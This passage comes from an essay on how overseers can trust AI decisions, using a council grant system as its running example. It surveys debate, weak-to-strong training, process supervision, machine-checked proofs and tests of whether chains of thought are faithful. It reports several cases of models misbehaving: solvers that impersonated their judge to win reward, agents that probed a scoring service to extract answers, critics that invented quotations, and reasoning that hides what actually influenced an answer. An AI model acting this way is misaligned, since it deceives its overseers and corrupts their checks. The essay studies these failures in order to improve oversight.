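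The 3/*n* rule also requires future cases to resemble the ones reviewers checked. A clean record from three dry winters is weak evidence of accuracy in a wet one. The checked cases must also be independent of one another. If all 3,000 houses followed one builder's standard design, System A could judge them all correctly just by being right about that design, and the council would have learned little about other houses.

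A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only then. The council can guard against this by checking real decisions, chosen at random after System A has made them, so that nothing distinguishes the checked cases in advance. These checks work because the council can reverse a wrong refusal. They do not protect against a system that behaves well until it can do something irreversible.

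Finally, a "clean" record means only that reviewers noticed no errors. If they miss half of all errors at random, 3,000 clean cases bound the error rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. No number of clean cases can bound the rate of a kind of error that reviewers never notice.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when the executor is better at the task than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with people recruited online, using 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly and the average person 75.1%. If a reviewer of average accuracy had marked the AI against their own verdicts, and the two had made mistakes independently, the AI would have appeared right only about 69% of the time, and the reviewer would have been wrong in most of the disagreements.

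The people were still useful, because overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers gave them the sentences on which the AI was least confident and took a majority vote. So a weaker overseer can improve on a stronger system if something indicates which cases to check. But the answer key came from careful human raters, so the experiment couldn't have detected a case in which the AI was right and they were wrong.

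### Helping a weaker judge with debate

Scalable oversight research tries to help weaker judges do better. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong AI model argue for opposite answers to a question, and each can attack what the other said in earlier rounds. A person or a weaker model then judges the exchange and picks an answer. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winner and hope that honesty will be the best strategy, because an opponent has an incentive to expose falsehoods.

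The debaters' arguments need not be the reasons that led either of them to its answer. The judge compares the arguments, and debate succeeds if this leads the judge to the right answer. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers and measure how often the judge picks correctly. They often compare the result with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half.

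*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an early experiment in which the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after hearing one human adviser. With the AI debaters then available, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing a single adviser, which is too close to distinguish.

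Hearing from only one side can be risky. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the mistakes judges made with human advisers to the advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes later work in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. This risk applies to System B as well as System A, since an executor that explains its own decisions is a single adviser. However, advisers in these experiments had to defend wrong answers half the time, and a good executor would do so much less often.

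More recent results favour debate, with qualifications. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), all five types of judge tested were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people's judgements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

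That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, with one model proposing an answer and a critic agreeing or disagreeing. Debate helped the judge in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. A councillor likewise gains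 little from an expert critic if she doesn't check the critic's claims.

### When the judge's approval becomes the target

A judge is harder to keep reliable when a model is learning to win the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in training.

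At first the solver improved, but then its answers got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. The solver had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its solutions. An overseer who saw only the scores would have thought the training was going well.

The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution and received whatever share of the votes the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and didn't collapse afterwards. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

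The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every exchange by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a second reply partly compensated for this. Debate seems to slow the corruption of a judge, but its rules need careful design, and Kenton and colleagues could tell which rules worked because they had an answer key.

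### Strong students with weak teachers

Weak-to-strong training takes a different approach. Instead of helping the overseer judge better, it tests whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from an overseer who is often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment, which has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher.
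2. Have the weak teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well the student could have done. This is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

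A student can outdo its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in its original training, so the teacher's labels mainly need to indicate what the task is. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the researchers' training method encouraged confidence in its own answers. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what human overseers do when they train AI systems.

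Wen, Qiu and colleagues later gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of tuning existing methods on a test of chat preferences. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a model and data from Anthropic's production work, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

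The agents also cheated. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. They worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a coding test, they ran the code to see whether it worked, and so learned nothing from the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

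A high score could therefore come from a good method or from a shortcut that only raised the score. Tests on harder questions didn't always distinguish the two, because some of the same shortcuts worked there as well. The researchers recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets, which still only checks results. Overseers can also look at what the agents did, which people can follow for now. Wen and colleagues expect that people will no longer be able to do so if developers reward results alone, and suggest also training agents to work in ways people can follow.

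### Questions that nobody can mark

Calculating either the judge's accuracy or the performance gap recovered requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that people won't have these for tasks that only superhuman models can do. The council has a smaller version of this problem. If System A predicts that a roof will last the year and refuses a grant, officers can wait and see whether it does. If it predicts that the roof will fail, the council pays for a new one and nobody learns whether the old one would have failed. The council could test these predictions by leaving some dangerous roofs unrepaired, but it would struggle to defend that to the residents.

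To rely on the system's predictions of failure, the council must therefore extrapolate from cases it can check. One way to support this extrapolation is to test whether oversight keeps working as the overseen model grows stronger, using questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that did this with four oversight games and found that success fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger. For weak-to-strong training, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the teacher and student are closer in size. Both trends suggest that oversight will work less well when systems are far more capable than the people overseeing them.

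Theory could also support the extrapolation. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed forms of debate in which an honest debater needs only modest computing power, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. A theorem like this applies to questions whose answers nobody has checked, but only if real debaters and judges satisfy its assumptions.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about their own experiments. Today's models learned from text that people wrote, so human-level answers may be easier to draw out of them than superhuman knowledge would be. Future models may also be much better at predicting what a human teacher would say, so they might learn to copy the teacher's mistakes even when they could give the right answer.

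One AI system might always give the right answer, while another gives the right answer when people can check it and otherwise gives the answer they would like. Both would get full marks on every test with an answer key. To tell them apart, an overseer needs evidence about how they reach their answers, perhaps from their training or from inspecting their internal workings.

Defenders of the outcome-based view must therefore concede that an overseer needs some knowledge of the process when nobody can check the answers. Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism already allowed for this by requiring more than a good test score. The concession is limited, because the overseer needs only grounds for trusting the system in general, which is much less than knowing the grounds for each of its decisions.

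### Marking the answer or marking the working

Developers face a similar choice when they train models to reason. They can give feedback only on the final answer (outcome supervision) or on each step of the written reasoning (process supervision).

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on primary school maths problems. Models trained with either kind got similar numbers of final answers wrong, but the reasoning behind their right answers differed. Among models trained directly on final answers, even the best had a mistaken step behind 12.4% of its correct answers, compared with 3.8% for the paper's best process-based method. These estimates are noisy because people checked only 200 solutions per model.

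Anyone who looked only at final answers would have thought the methods about equally good. Whether the hidden mistakes matter depends on the cases that come later. Suppose System A correctly refuses a household, but does so because of past refusals in its street. A reviewer who checks only the verdict records a success, but the system will wrongly refuse the next qualifying family that moves in. A reviewer who could see the faulty step would know about the problem before it caused an error.

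Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision also improved final answers on harder problems. They had people label 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and used the labels to train a model that grades solutions. When this grader chose the best of many attempts, its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers.

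Later work has made the choice less clear. Labelling steps is expensive, so developers usually have a trained model grade them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a system can learn to exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the risk of rewarding fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Its method mainly rewards correct final answers and uses step grades only to rank the wrong attempts.

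Feedback on outcomes can teach a model to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to label each step of a solution and then judge the final answer, but rewarded it only for the final judgement. Its score for locating the first error in a maths solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. They explain this with a bound from information theory. If a model can't judge the answer at a glance, and the steps determine whether the answer is right, then it must learn something about the steps to judge answers accurately.

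The bound is weaker where the steps only loosely determine the result. An AI agent can run a bad search and still complete its task, or do everything properly and fail because a website is down. On tasks like these, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Many decisions that people want to delegate are more like these tasks than like maths problems.

Outcome supervision isn't available when there is no short answer to compare, as with a proof, which consists of its steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find flaws in proofs without a reference solution, starting from proofs that experts had scored. They noticed that this verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score, even if it invented the flaws. So they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. With the verifier's help, their system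 scored 118 out of 120 on a 2024 university maths competition in which the best human score was 90.

The same problem arises when a proof is checked, because a checker that invents flaws can still reach the right verdict on the wrong grounds. Shao and colleagues fixed this by examining the checker's grounds. This mattered in practice because a proof-writer can't improve its work by correcting mistakes that aren't there.

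### Proofs that a machine has checked

Formal mathematics is the field where an overseer can come closest to certainty about a result without understanding why it is true. In the language Lean, a person or an AI system can write a statement and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. If the computer accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if human readers find the argument obscure.

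In October 2026 an OpenAI system used this kind of proof to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of making *n* true-or-false choices that together satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that any method must take exponential time. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported that the running time of the system's method grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), which is more slowly than any exponential.

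The refutation came with a Lean proof, so mathematicians could know it was correct before many people had worked through it. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) were discussing it in *Computational Complexity* by 28 October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Aaronson wrote that he and others were still struggling to digest earlier AI results.

Experts may presume that a proof is correct before they fully understand it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem in quantum computing and left a stronger version open, and OpenAI's AI has since proved that version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct, citing its version in Lean, a computer proof checker, but expects to need some time to digest it. Quanta reports that a Lean check also gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids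 flow.

These cases show that someone can know a result is right without understanding why, but they don't show that an overseer can ignore the grounds. Lean checks every step of the argument, which is a very thorough form of process supervision. People can skip the steps because they have good reason to trust Lean. System A produces no written argument from the application to the word "refused", so a program has nothing comparable to check.

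Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose the definition of 3-SAT in the Lean file had by mistake covered only lists with very few conditions. Lean would have accepted a valid proof about that easier problem, but the proof would not have settled the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Checking the statement takes expertise, but much less work than following the proof, because a reader has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents another set of AI-generated proofs, OpenAI's researchers write that they helped to formalise the proofs and take responsibility for their correctness.

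The council could use the same division of labour for its income rule. A short program could check that each refusal follows from the rule and the payslips, and nobody would need to know how System A had reached it. But the program would also confirm the refusal of the woman whose insurance payment counted as income. Any mistake there would be in the rule itself, and only the councillors can decide whether the rule matches what they intended.

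### Decisions without an answer key

Some decisions, such as how to allocate donated kidneys, have no formal statement to check and no fact that will later prove them right. In the early 2000s, the American allocation system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that people questioned whether the system was fair to the elderly and to different demographic groups, and whether it recognised medical urgency. The process of replacing it took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, and both doctors and patient groups praised the new formula, which weighed ten factors.

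Doctors could have tested how well the old formula predicted years of life gained, but no test could have shown how heavily to weigh those years against a longer wait. If one formula was "more correct" than the other, it was because the people on whose behalf it was used would endorse it after considering the alternatives.

Researchers can measure endorsement, so they use it in place of an answer key. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, on small groups discussing divisive questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Participants wrote down their opinions. One model drafted many group statements, another predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used those rankings to hold a simulated election. Participants then voted on the leading statements and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.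 Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators.

After the round of criticism, the system gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. Whether this is a fault depends on how much protection minorities should have, which the participants' approval ratings don't determine. The designers can change the weight by using a different rule to count the predicted votes, but someone with authority has to choose that rule.

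Endorsement is also easier to manipulate than the answer to a maths problem. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when a question is subjective. Their solver learned to win over its judge even on problems with definite answers, and they could detect this only because they knew the answers. When approval is the standard, a system that has manipulated its principals will look like one that has served them well.

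The council could reduce this risk by collecting the councillors' views before System A decides. It might show them 200 pairs of applications, such as one from a family with a leaking roof and one to repair a crumbling Georgian terrace, and ask which should get the money. If the system made the same choices, the council would have some evidence that it weighs hardship against heritage as the councillors do, without having seen its grounds. This would work only where the councillors agree with one another and would give the same answers if asked again a month later.

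Even if the system agreed with the councillors on all 200 pairs, it could be following a different principle. Suppose the poorer families in the sample also needed cheaper repairs. A system that favoured cheap repairs would match the councillors on every pair, but would disagree with them when a poor family needed an expensive roof repair.

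## Whether the reasons an AI gives are the ones that produced its decision

If a council suspected its system of favouring cheap repairs over poor families, it could ask which principle the system follows, but only System B would provide an answer. And if System B's letters cite a household's income when the household was actually refused because of the street it lives on, the council has given up accuracy for reasons that played no part in the decision.

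### Explanations built afterwards

One way to get reasons from an opaque system is to run a second program that describes its behaviour, as Owen did with LIME. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses geometry to explain the limits of LIME's weighted sums. A straight line can stay close to a curve near one point, but it can't follow the whole curve. The weights that LIME reports for two loan applicants may therefore differ, even though the bank used the same model for both.

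SHAP, the other leading method, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books, the ride costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books, his poor customer rating raises the price to $15, and adding Alice costs $5. Alice's fair share is the average of what she adds in the two cases, (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50, and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50. SHAP treats the items in a file as the passengers and the model's output as the fare.

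The shares add up correctly, but the averaging can hide how the inputs work together. Suppose one system gives a refusal score of 1 to households that are both near the income limit and on a certain street, and 0 to everyone else. Another system adds 0.5 for being near the limit and 0.5 for being on the street. For a household with both features, the rule gives each feature half the credit in either system. But if the household moved to another street, its score would fall to 0 in the first system and to 0.5 in the second.

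A counterfactual explanation makes a narrower claim, which anyone who can rerun the system can check. The claim can be true but incomplete. A letter might truthfully tell a family that they would have received the grant if their income had been £500 lower, without telling them that the system would also have paid if their address had been different.

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, compare what such tools do with the purposes reasons serve in law. They conclude that the tools do little to improve decisions, respect people's autonomy or support due process, but are very good at making people trust the system. This is dangerous because people would trust a bad system as readily as a good one.

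### Asking the model itself

Language models can produce reasons without a second program. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these reasons are not really explanations, because a request for an explanation only starts another run of the model, which has no record of the calculations behind its first answer. He mentions the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that the cases were in the main legal databases.

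Sarkar's argument shows that a model's explanation is not a readout of the process that produced its answer, but the explanation may still be correct. The model reads the same file again when it explains its decision, so whatever made income count heavily in the decision may also lead the model to mention income in the explanation. Researchers have to test how often this happens.

Many current models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is more likely to be the real reasoning than an explanation written afterward, because the model can use it when producing the answer. But the answer may already be largely determined before the model starts writing.

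### The planted hint

In the standard test of such reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

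Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across hint types, it was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Deference to experts and consistency with past decisions are also common influences on officials, so an overseer would particularly want to know about them.

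DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. These figures are therefore not good evidence of rapid progress since 2025. The overall rate also depends on the judge used to classify the cases. It rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when Young classified the same 10,276 cases with a different method.

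Models mention the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap across 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases.

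An applicant is in that position because she receives a letter but not the working behind it. The council could keep the working and compare it with the letters, but some developers don't release it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out several leading commercial models because the companies supplied only summaries of the reasoning.

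Even a model's full chain of thought may add less information than it seems to. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used simple classifiers to predict whether a model would use a hint, based on its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers did as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought, so the hint's influence was apparently detectable inside the model before the reasoning began.

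The hint test has weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently between runs, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. Better models are also swayed by planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful.

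### Newer tests

Other researchers now directly measure how much each reasoning step influences the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model's reasoning after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model went back to check for a mistake in two steps that looked almost the same. The first check made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

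Readers would struggle to tell which steps mattered. AI judges that saw only the text did somewhat better than a simple baseline at picking out those steps, but much worse than they could have done. A judge trained for the task did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a right one. In 61% of one small reasoning model's responses, the model's chance of getting the right answer was above 50% from the first step to the last, which means that much of what it wrote after the first step can't have mattered very much.

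Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that if a model's explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They might show a predictor, which is another AI model, that a model has diagnosed heart disease in one patient, and ask what it will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects. The predictor guesses once without the model's explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

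score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanations and 85% with them, the explanations score 25%, because they added 5 of a possible 20 percentage points. The 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations were informative on average. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

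One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2. It had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

The average score was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas like this one. This is a problem for the procedural view, because a principal most needs an executor's reasons when the decision depends on values. If System B explained how it had weighed a family's hardship against the decay of a historic building, the councillors might learn very little from the explanation about what the system would do next.

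The council also can't infer from System B's accuracy that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its decisions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistently clear link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning is and whether its answer is correct.

The most dependable way to find out what influenced a decision is to change the input and run the system again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI investigator that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma model had said that a piece of code generated random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. The investigator tested whether the code's labels, "max" and "min", were responsible. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those labels, and once with the neutral labels "a" and "b".

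An investigation like this costs one or two dollars, so at a similar cost the council could investigate all 10,000 grant decisions for $10,000 to $20,000 a year. It would need the right to rerun the system, which a developer might refuse.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped an AI agent predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The outputs usually described both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs described the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed. This result gives less reason for Caputo's hope that courts could one day inspect an AI system's real grounds, though the same kinds of tools have worked when researchers planted an odd behaviour for them to find.

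### Reasons that people can check

Reasons can be useful even if they don't describe how a system reached its answer, as long as they let someone check whether the answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility and distinguish it from explainability, which means describing the model's reasoning, good or bad.

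Researchers trained a model on primary school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The researchers then tried a different kind of training, which works in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
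2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so it has to learn to catch subtler mistakes.

By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before this training, and many more of the answers were right. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

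The method also needed a verifier of the right size. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed this, but they suspect the method can't work with a very weak verifier. If so, it may fail when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers.

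Kim and Lee avoided losing accuracy for the sake of clarity by dividing the work between two models. One learned to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. The models were small, and nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The result still suggests that much of the loss of accuracy comes from training one model to be both correct and clear.

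Readers of a rewritten solution don't learn how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a rewriting "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, even when it changes the steps. In the terms used for the grant case, the second model's rewriting is a justification rather than an explanation.

Without special training, more capable models' reasoning may be harder to follow. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether the weak models could finish the problem. Across 12 stronger models, the more accurate ones tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh in helpfulness, though Kimi K2 Thinking, also one of the most accurate, was the most helpful.

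### Whether the real causes matter

Babic and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the real causes of an AI's decision. They argue that people affected by automated decisions need normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, rather than motivating reasons, which move someone to act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for a disease has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, since he could see his doctor without putting other patients at risk. Babic and colleagues also argue that we can trust a reliable system whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

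Their main analogy is an appeals court. The appeal judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and don't try to find out whether she privately favours the police. Similarly, suppose a hospital's algorithm puts a patient near the bottom of the queue for a kidney. His place is justified if it reflects things like medical need and the chance of a successful transplant. If the algorithm ranked fifty young, healthy Black patients below fifty older white patients in poor health, we could see that something was wrong without knowing how it worked.

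This is a strong argument because a good reason is good no matter who gives it. If a family's income is above the council's limit, that justifies the refusal whether System B, an officer or a neighbour points it out. A mathematical proof is equally valid however its author came to think of it.

However, two of the paper's examples suggest that what caused a decision matters as well as the merits of the reasons given for it. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A bribed judge could still write an excellent opinion, so the bribe would be irrelevant if only the merits of her reasons counted. American courts go further with agencies. Under the *Chenery* rule, they won't uphold an agency's order on good grounds that the agency didn't rely on.

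The other example is a fair and transparent algorithm for allocating organs, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Babic and colleagues use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always lead people to trust it. It also shows why someone might want to know the real grounds for a decision. A hospital could give most of the drivers a respectable justification based on age and medical need without telling them that their cars had counted against them.

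The opposing view is that an executor's answerability concerns its actual reasons, because those determine what it will do next. Babic and colleagues recognise that we ask about people's motives to predict what they will do. They think the same question is inappropriate for machines because machines don't generally have "readily discernible motivations". But an overseer doesn't need to find a motive. Once Karvonen and colleagues knew that the labels had misled Gemma, they could predict when it would make the same mistake, which is most of what an overseer wants from a reason.

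Applicants need to predict decisions too. Suppose System B refuses the woman whose insurance payment counted as income, and its letter correctly cites the twelve-month rule. She waits four months and applies again. If the system refused her because of her street, it will refuse her again, and she will have lived with a leaking roof for those four months because she relied on a sound justification that wasn't the reason for the decision.

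An outsider who has studied an AI system's decisions may be able to explain them almost as well as the system can. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 30% and 36%, and the replacements between 28% and 33%. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information that an outsider's lack, but the advantage is only two to four points. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's.

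### How well people report their own reasons

People are not reliable sources on their own reasons either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly preferred the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then handed them the photograph they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they had preferred that face.

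Judges may be no better than AI at giving the reasons that produced their decisions. Babic and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues, who found that Israeli parole judges ruled in prisoners' favour more often just after a meal break. Critics have replied that the order of the cases could explain much of this. Even if the effect is real, the study shows only that something outside the law influenced the judges, not that they gave insincere reasons.

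These findings give the justifiability side one argument. Courts and councils have worked for centuries without reliable reports of why their officials decided as they did, so rejecting an AI system just because its reports are imperfect would be a double standard.

The real causes of a choice can still matter despite these findings. A shop that wanted to sell more stockings would care about the effect of position, whatever reasons its customers gave. The psychologists discovered that effect by varying the position and watching what people chose. The council can test System B in the same way, and more easily than it could test an officer. It can submit one household's file thirty times with different addresses, whereas an officer who had already decided the case would remember it.

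People also have a reason to stand by what they have said. An officer who tells a family that income decided its case will find it awkward to ignore income in the next one, especially if colleagues are watching, so a stated reason can guide later decisions even if it didn't cause the first. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that machines don't feel this social pressure. GPT-5.2 cited its principle of inaction, then abandoned it when the men and women changed places. An AI system's stated reasons will constrain it only if its developers train it to follow them or someone checks that it does.

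### The demands that survive

Several procedural demands don't depend on faithful explanations. The councillors wrote the income rule, so they can defend it in public and residents can object to it, however System B reaches its decisions. An applicant can still correct a mistake in her file or submit a roofer's report about rotten rafters. If the letter cites an income above the limit, she can compare the figure with her payslips, and the comparison is just as useful if the system never used the figure. These demands need a published rule, an accurate record and someone with the power to change the result.

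Unfaithful explanations do more damage to an applicant's ability to plan, because she needs to know what would change the result. The council should therefore test the advice in its letters before sending them. If the advice is to reapply when the family's income falls below the limit, an officer can enter the lower income and check whether System B would pay.

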